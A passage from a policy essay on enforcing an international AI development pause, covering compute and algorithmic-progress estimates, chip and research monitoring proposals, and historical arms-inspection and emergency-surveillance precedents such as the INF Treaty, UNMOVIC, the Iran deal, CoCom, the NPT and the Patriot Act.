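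Falling hardware prices add to the problem. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), Matthew Barnett, a critic of long pauses, put the price of 10^24 FLOP at about $1 million and thought human-level AI might eventually need no more compute than that. He calculated that if an international ban raised hardware prices by 1,000%, ordinary progress might reverse the increase within a decade. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives a faster trend, in which a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year. At that rate, the increase would be reversed in about six years.

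But his calculation assumes that chips keep improving during the ban. A pause on the MIRI draft's terms would restrict research into better chips, which would slow the trend he extrapolated. His figures are now mainly of historical interest. Methods have also improved faster than hardware, and their improvement is harder to stop.

### How fast methods improve

The threefold figure comes from Ho and colleagues, who studied models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only the compute used in pretraining. Several other estimates are close to it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of about three- or fourfold a year, one of them a guess by Amodei. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. *From AGI to ASI* cites a 2025 estimate of about sixfold for modern models.

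The highest estimates, unlike the threefold figure, include gains from post-training, the later stages in which developers teach a model to reason and follow instructions. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how quickly the training compute needed to reach a given score fell, by fitting a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model. The median across scores was 16-fold a year, and an average using the researcher's own weights was 60-fold. The researcher forecast about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

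A similar calculation in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gave estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10. The paper calls the method "quite unreliable". Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also guesses tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, and says the guess could easily change. Few companies publish how much compute they used, some have better methods than others, and some train their models to do well on the tests. Each of these could distort the estimates considerably.

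The table applies the formula to several of these rates. The slowest, 2.2-fold, comes from a study discussed below.

| Yearly gain | 16 chips' work fits on one | 10^24 FLOP falls to 10^22 | 10^26 FLOP falls to 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | 3.5 years | 5.7 years | 11.5 years |
| 3-fold | 2.5 years | 4.2 years | 8.4 years |
| 6-fold | 1.5 years | 2.6 years | 5.1 years |
| 10-fold | 1.2 years | 2 years | 4 years |
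| 60-fold | 8 months | 13 months | 2.2 years |

The 60-fold row is probably too pessimistic for a pause. It describes catching up to a level that somebody else has already reached. Part of that speed comes from distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the training compute. During a pause, nobody would have a teacher more capable than the models that already existed. The catch-up figures are therefore a better guide to how soon small groups could reproduce today's best systems than to how soon they could surpass them.

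### Whether progress would continue without large training runs

All these rates come from years in which companies were also building much larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) presents evidence that the rates are connected to this growth in scale. Most of the measured gain between 2017 and 2023 could come from two changes, the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both help more at larger scale. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the older design at 10^15 FLOP, and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16.

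If this pattern holds, a ban on large runs would also slow the progress that weakens the ban. Somebody with 16 chips would gain less from a new method than a company with 100,000. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, so the study's estimate for 10^23 FLOP, a gain of about 2.2-fold a year, is an extrapolation. Epoch AI also points out that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. The writer thinks better data is the more likely explanation, and a small group could keep improving its data during a pause.

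Researchers can also develop new methods with few chips. Aaron Scher's *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) cites Peter Barnett's earlier finding that developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to create about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher calls clusters of that size "effectively undetectable", and the MIRI draft would let people keep twice as many chips without monitoring. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers would eventually want a bigger cluster to test them.

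### Watching researchers instead of home computers

MIRI would restrict AI research so that the limit on chips could stay where it is. Peter Barnett thinks governments would need some restrictions of this kind to restrain AI for more than a few months.

The restrictions might work even if some people broke them. Scher guesses informally that making frontier research a crime would cut the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, a threefold gain would take ten years instead of one, and a hundredfold gain 42 years instead of 4.2. Progress would probably slow by less than that, because the remaining researchers would pursue the most promising ideas first.

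Governments would instead have to watch the researchers, who are far fewer than the owners of home computers. But inspectors would have to find out what the researchers were thinking about, writing and telling one another.

Scher lists 28 mechanisms that could help. Eight are for finding or deterring secret projects, twelve apply to organizations known to be capable of forbidden research, five check what monitored chips are doing, and three are meant to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading. Some are much more intrusive than others.

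Whistleblower channels are among the mildest forms of monitoring. Scher uses as a model an American program for reporting financial crimes, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Companies could also have several employees regularly sign statements that no forbidden research was under way. This would be cheap, but a determined cheater could easily defeat it.

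Under other mechanisms, inspectors could oversee monitoring software on researchers' work computers, review researchers' plans before they started and their papers before they published, or make researchers work in secure rooms without their phones. Scher also includes sting operations and lie detectors, although scientists haven't established that lie detectors are reliable for screening.

If existing AI models could do forbidden research, inspectors would want software to scan the requests people send to those models and the answers they get back. To give high confidence, the scanning would have to cover virtually every cluster able to run such a model. Many AI companies already scan for misuse, but a treaty would make scanning an international obligation. Although MIRI's approach exempts home computers, in this case it could still lead to monitoring of what people ask an AI at home.

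Scher prefers automated checks that pass a case to a human only when they find something suspicious. Software could, for example, read the code for every training run on a monitored cluster and look for unfamiliar methods. A secret group might still invent something on eight chips, but it could not use a large monitored cluster to exploit the invention.

Governments could most easily introduce whistleblowing, interviews, traditional spying and signed statements. Checks on how chips are used still need a lot of development. Scher warns that, without safeguards, governments could use some of the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He is uncertain how well any of them would work, and considers secret data centers the hardest problem. If AI systems take over most AI research, a secret project will need only chips and a capable model, and governments will learn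 much less from interviewing human researchers.

### The size at which enforcement breaks down

How far monitoring would have to spread also depends on how small a cluster inspectors can find. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) call the point at which a control stops working its "enforcement breaking point". They divide enforcement into keeping monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bringing new chips under control, and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to reach its breaking point first, because small clusters look like ordinary buildings.

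| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | How much it stands out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | Unusual on a building this small |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Packaged air conditioners | Fits in a 12-meter container; 43% of US commercial buildings have such units |

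Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that computing clusters become hard to detect below roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, provided the owner isn't trying to hide them. In one test, software that examined satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. An owner who did try to hide might conceal a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten think that on the order of a million of the roughly 20 million advanced AI chips made so far might remain unaccounted for. Their estimate of the detection limit rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller clusters.

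In *Is a pause enforceable?*, they conclude that a pause seems enforceable as long as the forbidden training needs more than about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Over three months at 40% of peak speed, that many chips would do:

10^4 × 0.4 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

The MIRI draft's ban starts at a thirtieth of this, so enforcing it would depend on informants and sales records from the first day. Two other proposals in the paper would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP. If that were the right limit today, a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency would bring the dangerous size down to the breaking point in about three years, and a sixfold gain would do so in about two. A short pause with a high limit could therefore end before inspectors had to search small buildings, but a ten-year pause could not unless progress in training methods slowed sharply.

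Pooling chips across many small clusters would make the problem worse. In response, Peter Barnett suggests capping an unmonitored cluster's memory or lowering its permitted size. He also suggests asking internet providers to look for suspicious patterns of data transfer. That would extend monitoring to networks that everybody uses, although competent cheaters might still disguise their traffic.

### Controlling the machines that make chips

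Governments could try to control the supply of AI chips instead of searching ever smaller buildings. If every new chip went straight from the factory into a monitored facility, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten find that this kind of tracking does not stop working at any particular cluster size, though stealing enough chips for a dangerous run would become easier as the number needed fell.

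Control of the factories would weaken over time. A factory for leading AI chips is too large and complex to build in secret today. If a dangerous run needed fewer or simpler chips, a smaller factory might be enough. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips. They also expect any secret factory to be easier to find than the clusters that used its chips.

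The MIRI draft already treats equipment for making AI chips more strictly than the chips themselves. Members could normally sell one another chips, subject to tracking, but would need the agreement of the whole Executive Council to sell the equipment. Scher and colleagues explain that AI chips are typically in use for only a few years, while a factory can supply a country long after the country has left the treaty.

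Putting the controls here would appeal to anyone worried about surveillance, because inspectors would deal with a small number of companies and some very large machines, and would have little reason to monitor the public. But the controls would not cover chips already sold, including the graphics cards in home computers, which Koopmanschap and Barten leave out of their analysis. If older kinds of chips became good enough for dangerous training, the controls would also have to cover factories that make parts for cars and phones.

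Supply controls also could not keep up with fast progress in methods. Suppose no new chips reached hidden clusters and a fifth of the hidden chips failed each year. What the remaining chips could achieve would change each year by a factor of:

With methods improving threefold: 0.8 × 3 = 2.4

With methods improving by 12%: 0.8 × 1.12 ≈ 0.9

In the first case, the hidden chips would become more dangerous every year even as their number fell. The second case assumes that research restrictions cut a threefold gain to a tenth of its pace, so the danger from hidden chips would slowly shrink. Equipment controls could therefore replace a search of small buildings only if something else slowed the research.

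### What would settle the question

We don't know how fast methods would improve if nobody were allowed to run large experiments. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of research bans to future work. Researchers could estimate part of this rate without a treaty. Several good teams could spend a year trying to cut the compute needed for a fixed set of capabilities, using no more than 16 H100s each and no outputs from stronger models. A trusted laboratory would then test their methods at a larger scale to see which gains remained. If the teams achieved a threefold gain in that year, then at that rate the compute required would fall 59,000-fold during a ten-year pause that restricted only chips, and monitoring would have to spread to smaller computers or fail. If they achieved a 12% gain, the compute required would fall about threefold over ten years, and the limit on chips could stay roughly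 where it started.

Governments would also need to know whether inspectors can detect forbidden research without reading everything researchers write. A few companies could volunteer for a trial in which some employees secretly worked on a harmless topic that the rules treated as forbidden. Inspectors would try to find them, first with automated code review and whistleblower channels, then with interviews and monitoring software. The trial should count false accusations as well as missed projects. If the first two methods caught most violations, governments would have much less reason to read researchers' messages. A second trial would have to let AI systems do the secret work, since few human researchers might be left to interview by the time governments agreed to a pause.

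## Whether international inspection regimes end with their purpose

States have let rivals' inspectors into missile factories and nuclear plants for decades, and some of those arrangements have ended. Five cases suggest what might happen to the monitoring of an AI pause: American and Soviet missile inspections, UN weapons inspections in Iraq, the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, the West's Cold War export controls, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

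### Missile inspectors at Votkinsk and Magna

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Each country's inspectors visited the other's bases and watched the banned missiles being destroyed. Inspectors also lived beside one missile plant in each country, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, and checked what left the plant. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the Americans at Votkinsk X-rayed missiles in rail cars to see whether they were of a banned type.

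The ban and the inspections had different terms. Under the text in the Arms Control Association's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (1987), the ban had no end date, but the right to inspect lasted 13 years. The number of short-notice inspections that each side could make also fell over time, from 20 a year to 15 and then to 10:

3 × 20 + 5 × 15 + 5 × 10 = 185 inspections

Monitoring at the gates could end sooner. If neither country assembled missiles resembling the banned ones for 12 months, each would lose the right to monitor the other's plant until one of them started again. A pause agreement could use a similar rule, with inspectors leaving a data center once its owner had removed the fast links needed for training and returning if the owner reinstalled them.

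The two countries destroyed the last banned missiles in May 1991 and kept inspecting for another ten years. When inspections ended as planned on 31 May 2001, the United States had made 540 and the other parties 311, according to International Information Programs' *U.S. Envoy Welcomes Conclusion of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). Officials had signed an agreement on closing the gate monitoring posts the previous December, according to the Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed*. Both sides could continue monitoring by satellite.

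When the INF Treaty inspections ended, Russian inspectors left Magna. American inspectors stayed at Votkinsk because START, a 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, gave them a separate right to monitor the plant there, according to the Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections*. Russia had a similar right at a plant in Promontory, Utah, but never used it. The Promontory right expired in April 2001, a year after the United States gave notice that it had stopped producing the missile assembled there, according to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *DTRA Link Making the World Safer*.

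From 2001 the monitoring was one-sided, and Russia came to resent it. When START was about to expire, the United States asked to keep its inspectors at Votkinsk, and Russia refused. The last 20 inspectors left on 4 December 2009, according to AFP's *US, Russia uphold 'spirit' of expiring nuclear pact* (2009). The post had opened under a 13-year right and lasted 21 years, but only because Moscow had signed a second treaty that allowed it.

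Both governments planned the departure in detail. They agreed to list everything at the site as equipment to take home, equipment to hand over, or buildings to return, according to a leaked American cable published in Scoop's *Cablegate* (2009). Russian experts would examine the American equipment as it was packed, and each side would keep a copy of the final monitoring report. A source told the newspaper Izvestia that only the inspectors' housing remained and that nobody was going to tear it down, according to a translation in Watching America's *“Bulava” Was Left Unsupervised* (2009).

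The American On-Site Inspection Agency lasted longer than the inspections it was created for. The Pentagon founded it in 1988 for the 13-year INF regime. By 1996 it also handled inspections under several other agreements and supported the UN inspectors in Iraq, according to GPO's *On-Site Inspection Agency* (1996). In 1998 it became part of the new Defense Threat Reduction Agency, as the Arms Control Association reported. Most of its new work came from treaties that governments had signed for reasons unrelated to the agency.

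### Iraq and the mission with nothing to do

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. A UN commission, replaced in 1999 by one called UNMOVIC, searched weapons sites and monitored civilian factories that could make weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) covered the nuclear program. The inspections had no end date. The embargo on Iraqi exports would stay in place until the Council agreed that Iraq had disarmed, and any permanent member could veto that finding.

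UN weapons inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes. They returned in November 2002 and left for good the next March, before the American-led invasion. In January 1999, American officials acknowledged to reporters that US intelligence officers had worked under cover on the inspection teams. Removing every monitoring device on the last day of a treaty would not prevent this kind of function creep, because it happened while the inspections were still in use.

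After the invasion, American search teams found no stockpiles of banned weapons, and the government that UNMOVIC had been set up to inspect was gone. UNMOVIC continued for four more years, reporting to the Council "without any substantial functions", according to Security Council Report, an organization that follows the Council's work. Council members disagreed about how to end the mission and whether to keep a roster of its experts. On 29 June 2007 the Council ended the mandate and closed the IAEA's Iraq office, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors’ Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007). Russia abstained because the Council had not received the parts of an American report that dealt with certifying Iraq's disarmament, according to a cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*.

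Iraq still had to obey the weapons bans and had more than 7,900 items with both civilian and military uses, the Arms Control Association reported. The Council lifted most of those restrictions in December 2010. The archives were harder to deal with. Two days before the Council voted to end its mandate, UNMOVIC published a history of Iraq's programs that left out technical details useful for making weapons and the names of individuals and foreign companies. The same principles would govern access to the archives, according to the UN Security Council's meeting record. Files from an AI pause would raise a similar problem if they described dangerous training methods, because officials might consider them too useful to destroy but too dangerous to release.

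### Iran's staged expiry dates

Under the 2015 deal, Iran limited its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions, and the IAEA checked that it complied. Limits on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, would have started to lapse after 10 years, and the cap on enrichment would have lasted 15. Inspectors would have monitored centrifuge production for 20 years and uranium mining and milling for 25. The negotiators thus intended some monitoring to outlast the limits, presumably because a country worries its rivals most when it has just regained the freedom to enrich uranium.

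UN sanctions on Iran were due to expire permanently on 18 October 2025, as Takeyh (2025) of the Council on Foreign Relations explains. Until then, parties to the 2015 nuclear deal could restore them through a procedure called snapback. Thirty days after a complaint, the sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so force the sanctions to return.

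The United States left the Iran nuclear deal in 2018. Iran then exceeded the deal's limits, and in 2021 it stopped the extra monitoring. On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany started snapback, the process for restoring UN sanctions. They offered to extend the snapback deadline if Iran resumed talks with Washington, let inspectors do their work and addressed its stock of highly enriched uranium, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*. A resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed on 19 September, with four votes for and nine against, as the United Nations recorded. Six earlier resolutions came back into force on 27 September, three weeks before the deadline, according to AKP's *UN confirms reactivation of sanctions on Iran* (2025).

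Iran disputes this. Its Foreign Ministry maintains that all the resolutions ended on the original timetable, and a Russian envoy likewise said the sanctions would lose their relevance on 18 October, according to TASS's *Anti-Iranian sanctions, snapback mechanism to lose relevance on October 18* (2025). Governments therefore disagree about whether the deal's end date took effect.

Inspections in Iran have largely stopped. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and a second war began in February 2026. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (The Straits Times, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant that month but had no access to other facilities, and the IAEA said in November that it could not rule out diversion of nuclear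 material (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief said the IAEA could not demand access to sites under threat or attack while refusing to condemn the strikes on them (The Times of Israel, *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes on nuclear*, 2026).

### The export lists that outlived CoCom

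From 1950, the United States and its allies restricted exports to communist countries through a committee called CoCom. It had no inspectors and no founding treaty. Its members agreed on lists of weapons, nuclear goods and industrial technology, and any member could block another's request to sell a listed item. CoCom had no set end date, but its 17 members agreed to close it after the Soviet Union collapsed, and it stopped work on 31 March 1994.

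CoCom's members kept applying its export control lists under their own laws while they negotiated a successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement. It adopted its founding rules in July 1996, more than two years after CoCom closed. Its members include Russia, once CoCom's main target. They still share control lists, but each government decides on its own exports, and no member can veto another's.

The controls thus lost their original target and their collective veto, but the lists and the national licensing systems remained. The main US export-control statute lapsed in August 1994, and the president kept its regulations in force under emergency powers. When the United States restricted AI chips in 2022, it added them to the electronics and computer categories of a control list whose layout dates from CoCom's last years. A chip registry could similarly outlast a pause as a national licensing tool that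 no longer depended on the treaty.

### Nuclear safeguards and the 25-year decision

Defenders compare chip monitoring to the IAEA's nuclear inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which has been in force since 1970. The first American and Soviet drafts had no end date, but countries such as Italy and West Germany didn't want to bind themselves forever. As a compromise, Article X required a conference after 25 years to decide, by majority, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. On 11 May 1995, the members extended it indefinitely without a vote.

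The standard inspection agreements last as long as a state belongs to the treaty, so they continued too. The IAEA's powers later grew. After the Gulf War, inspectors had found a secret Iraqi nuclear program that ordinary safeguards had missed. In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gave inspectors wider access to look for undeclared work.

Individual items can still leave the system. Inspectors stop tracking nuclear material once a state has used it up or diluted it beyond recovery. Under the MIRI draft, a chip would similarly leave the register once officials certified its destruction. A whole country can also leave with three months' notice, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

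This regime is hard to call obsolete, since countries can still build nuclear weapons. But the treaty recognizes only five nuclear-armed states, and the other parties gave up some bargaining power over disarmament when they agreed to make the treaty permanent. Of the five cases, this regime comes closest to the lock-in that critics of a pause fear.

### Why some parts lasted

| Regime | Terms for ending | What ended | What remained |
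|---|---|---|---|
| INF inspections | 13 years | Inspections, on 31 May 2001 | The ban until 2019, the Votkinsk post until 2009 under START, and the American agency's staff and work |
| Iraq | A Security Council decision | Fieldwork in March 2003, mandate in June 2007 | Archives, and most weapons restrictions until 2010 |
| Iran | Different dates for different measures | Most extra monitoring, in 2021 | Ordinary safeguards that Iran mostly blocks, and disputed UN sanctions |
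| CoCom | None | The committee and its veto, on 31 March 1994 | Control lists and national licensing |
| NPT | A decision after 25 years | Nothing | The treaty, the inspections and the IAEA |

Fixed end dates worked when monitoring stopped by default. The United States could not keep its inspectors at Votkinsk in 2009 because Russia did not agree to let them stay. After 25 years, NPT members had to decide how long to extend the treaty, and ending it at once was not an option. In Iraq, ending the mission required a Security Council resolution, so the mission could stay in place, idle, during a long disagreement about its final report. Snapback made it easier to restore sanctions than to keep them lifted.

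A simple calculation shows how much this default can matter. Suppose that two governments decide independently, and each has an even chance of wanting the monitoring to end:

It continues until both agree to end it: 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% chance that it ends

It ends unless both agree to continue: 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 75% chance that it ends

With five governments, the chances would be about 3% and 97%. Real governments influence one another, but both calculations use the same preferences and differ only in the rule. The MIRI draft would continue until both founding powers agreed to change it.

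Reciprocity also seems to have helped the inspections end on time. While each country had inspectors in the other, both gained from the arrangement and had reason to want it to end on schedule. Once only the Americans had a post at a factory gate, Russia wanted them to leave, but the United States wanted to keep them there. Only one of the five regimes was reciprocal, so we can't separate the effect of reciprocity from that of the 13-year limit.

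Whether a regime targets a single state explains less about when it ends. Iraq and Iran both wanted the monitoring to end sooner than other governments did, and both obstructed it. But Iraq's inspections lost their purpose after an invasion, whereas Iran's mostly stopped even though their purpose remained. CoCom was also aimed at one bloc, and its members closed it fairly quickly after the bloc broke up.

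A standing agency can preserve expertise and make the next inspection regime easier to start. But the American agency could not keep inspectors at Votkinsk without Russian consent, and UNMOVIC was closed even though it had a staff. The IAEA would probably have survived even if the NPT had lapsed in 1995, because it is older than the treaty and had other work. Having a standing agency seems to explain the survival of institutions better than the survival of their legal powers.

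### When inspections stop too early

A regime can also fail by ending while it is still needed, and Iran is the clearest example. Before the June 2025 strikes, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. The Straits Times reported that more than 200 kilograms may remain at one site. That would be enough for at least four weapons by the IAEA's yardstick, and inspectors can't check it.

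A lapse in inspections can do damage even when no weapons exist, as it did in Iraq. During the nearly four years without inspections, outsiders had little reliable evidence about Iraq's programs. Without that evidence, American and British leaders made claims that proved wrong. They might have gone to war anyway, but a continuous inspection record would have made those claims easier to challenge.

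The INF Treaty's ban continued for 18 years after its inspections ended. The United States accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a cruise missile, and withdrew. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019). Inspectors at Votkinsk would probably not have caught the violation, since the plant there made ballistic missiles, but inspections elsewhere might have made the violation riskier. If an AI pause kept a training ban but let the monitoring expire, violations would have to be detected from outside, as they were under the INF Treaty after inspections ended, and a secret training run is harder to see from space than a missile test.

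A fixed end date can create a gap in monitoring too. When START expired in December 2009, the replacement treaty wasn't ready, and it took effect only in February 2011. The new treaty didn't provide for permanent monitors at missile plants and only required notice within 48 hours when a missile left one, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*. Russia had used the deadline to get rid of monitoring that the United States still wanted. In January 2023 the United States accused Russia of refusing the inspections that remained, and Russia suspended the treaty the following month.

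In these cases, early collapse seems to have done more harm than overlong monitoring. UNMOVIC wasted some money while idle, but the loss of access in Iran has left enough material for several bombs unverified. This comparison may not carry over to a pause, because none of the five regimes kept extensive records on ordinary companies and their staff. It also gives little weight to countries that consider the permanent division between nuclear and non-nuclear states unjust.

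### How a pause would differ

An AI pause would end when governments judged that more capable AI could be built safely. Inspectors could not establish this by counting, the way INF inspectors could count missiles until none were left. Iraq is a better comparison, because the Security Council had to decide whether it had enough evidence that something dangerous was absent, and members who disliked the answer could ask for more evidence. Governments would have even more room to disagree about AI, because the evidence would concern systems nobody had built yet.

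Setting a date would avoid an endless argument about proof, but the date might come before anyone had solved the safety problem. Governments could instead agree on short terms that lapse unless both sides renew them. Suppose a pause needs to last ten years, in two-year terms, and each renewal has a 90% chance of success. It needs four renewals:

0.9^4 ≈ 66%

The pause would then have about a one in three chance of ending early. If each renewal had a 98% chance of passing, the pause would last the full ten years about 92% of the time. Short terms protect against permanent monitoring but give the pause more chances to collapse, and compute overhang makes a collapse more dangerous. The parties could reduce that danger by setting different expiry dates for the training limits and the monitoring, as the Iran deal did.

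Russia had good reasons to check that the American inspectors had left Votkinsk, because they were foreigners at one of its most sensitive factories. An AI pause would differ because each government would also monitor its own companies and researchers, and rival governments might not care whether that domestic monitoring stopped when the foreign inspectors went home. Governments' record of giving up surveillance at home therefore matters as much for a pause as any of these treaties.

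Five cases can't show which explanation is right. The four proposed factors (an end date, reciprocity, a single target and a standing agency) can each be present or absent, which makes 16 possible combinations, and the sample contains at most five of them. The cases are also famous, and they influenced one another. START's inspections drew on the INF Treaty's, and discoveries in Iraq led to wider inspection powers under the NPT.

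Historians could test the pattern on a larger set, such as every international agreement since 1919 with on-site inspection or shared export controls. That would add the Allied inspectors who left Germany in 1927, the controls on West German arms after 1955, and the Chemical Weapons Convention. For each agreement, they would record when its purpose was achieved or abandoned, when the hardware, records, powers and institutions each ended, and whether the monitoring expired unless renewed. If regimes that needed renewal usually ended within a year or two of losing their purpose, and the others lasted much longer, a pause treaty should require renewal. If both kinds lasted equally long, requiring renewal would offer little protection.

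Records would be the hardest part to study, because intelligence agencies rarely reveal what they keep. The United States and China could learn something about this if each let the other monitor one of its data centers for a year, with the terms of removal agreed in advance. Outside auditors would then look for leftover devices and access rights, and for any new use of the data. A successful trial would provide little evidence about secret copies or a worldwide system, but it would show that the two governments could complete at least the visible steps of ending monitoring.

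## Whether governments give up emergency surveillance powers

If a pause ended on time and the foreign inspectors left, each government would still have the laws and records it used to monitor its own companies. Domestic politics would then determine what happened to the monitoring, as it has with emergency surveillance after wars, terrorist attacks and the COVID pandemic.

### The ratchet

The economist Robert Higgs gave the best-known pessimistic answer in *Crisis and Leviathan* (2012), a book he first published in 1987. He argued that wars and depressions did much to enlarge American government in the twentieth century. After each crisis the government shrank, but not back to the size it would otherwise have had. Coyne, in *The Legacy of Robert Higgs*, describes five stages of this "ratchet effect": normal growth, expansion when the public demands action, a peak, a partial retreat, and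 a new normal. The gap that remains is:

ratchet = size of government after the crisis − size it would have reached without the crisis

Nobody can observe how large a government would have become without a crisis, and critics of Higgs's thesis that crises permanently enlarge governments have focused on this. The economist Tyler Cowen noted that Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still has one of the largest governments in the developed world, relative to its economy. Bryan Caplan, another economist, replied on Econlib (2014) that the Swedish government's share of national income rose by 25 percentage points during the Second World War, compared with 35 in the United States, so Sweden went through the crisis even though it did not fight. Cowen answered that Swedish spending later returned to its long-run trend, so the war had not permanently enlarged the government. Higgs joined the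 discussion to complain that it had little to do with what he had written.

Higgs had a point, because he doesn't look only at spending. Coyne explains that Higgs also measures a government's scope, the range of things it has the power to do, and that an agency with a small budget can have a very wide scope. A chip registry would be a good example, since it would be a tiny part of a national budget. Higgs adds in the Independent Institute's *Underappreciated Aspects of the Ratchet Effect* that there is no ready set of numbers for studying changes in scope. Including scope therefore makes his thesis more relevant to surveillance but also harder to test.

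Higgs's own history includes cases where government gave up substantial powers or declined to take them. The US government quickly dismantled much of its system for controlling the economy after 1945, though a peacetime draft soon returned and the public had become more willing to accept a large government. In the depression of the 1890s, President Grover Cleveland refused to expand federal power. Higgs concludes that a crisis enlarges government only where people's beliefs allow it. His thesis therefore implies that something will remain after an emergency, but we can't use it to predict which powers will go.

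### What an expiry date changes

The usual remedy is a sunset clause, which makes a law expire unless the legislature renews it. Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, explains why these clauses should work in the United States. Presidents usually veto bills that would take away their powers, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. A president and 34 senators can therefore keep a permanent law in force. If the law has a sunset clause, a majority in either chamber can end it by refusing to renew it.

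The objection to expiry dates is that they also make laws easier to pass. *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (Berman, 2013) argues that worried legislators accept harsh measures because they look temporary, and that later review seldom corrects them. *An Experimental Test of Sunset Clauses* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) also cites earlier research suggesting that laws with sunset clauses are more likely to pass.

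Some arithmetic shows when the clause would backfire. Suppose a permanent surveillance law has a 50% chance of passing and nobody ever repeals it, while a sunset clause raises its chance of passing to 65%. The power is then less likely to exist after the deadline only if:

0.65 × chance of renewal < 0.50, so the chance of renewal must be below about 77%

Experiments in Israel suggest that it is easier to renew an emergency power than to get it approved in the first place. *The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues, 2020) asked 1,206 people whether the security service should be allowed to use physical measures in interrogating terrorism suspects. Approval was 59% when the power was new and 75% when the question described it as already in force. It made little difference whether the power had been in force for six months or five years.

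An expiry date alone did not significantly raise support for the new power. But when a separate experiment offered several durations side by side, 44% of respondents chose a temporary version, 18% chose a permanent one, and 39% rejected the power. The respondents were members of the public answering questions about an imaginary policy, and some may have assumed that an existing power had proved useful. Even so, the results fit Berman's argument fairly well.

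In practice, legislatures often hold little debate before deciding whether to renew emergency powers. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* reports that only four members of the House of Lords spoke in a 2003 debate on renewing the power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely. A committee of MPs took 32 minutes to consider a five-year renewal of another set of counterterrorism powers.

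But *New Study Explores Relationship Between Temporary (Sunset) Legislation, Better Regulation* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2017) found that most of the temporary Israeli laws it covered had expired. Those were temporary laws in general, which may be easier to give up than security powers. Canada did let certain counterterrorism powers lapse on 1 March 2007, after opposition parties defeated a motion to extend them in February, according to Prospect's *Coronavirus and parliament* (2020). Parliament brought similar powers back in 2013.

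### Two American powers that expired

Congress passed Section 215 of the Patriot Act in October 2001, six weeks after the September 11 attacks. It let the FBI obtain business records and other "tangible things" for terrorism and espionage investigations, with an order from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which meets in secret. Section 215 was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress renewed it repeatedly.

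From 2006 the court let the National Security Agency (NSA) use Section 215 to collect records of most Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records included phone numbers and the times and lengths of calls, but not what people said. The government argued that all the records were relevant to terrorism investigations because some of them might be. This was function creep, even though the law's original purpose stayed the same. The public learned of the collection only when Edward Snowden leaked a court order in 2013.

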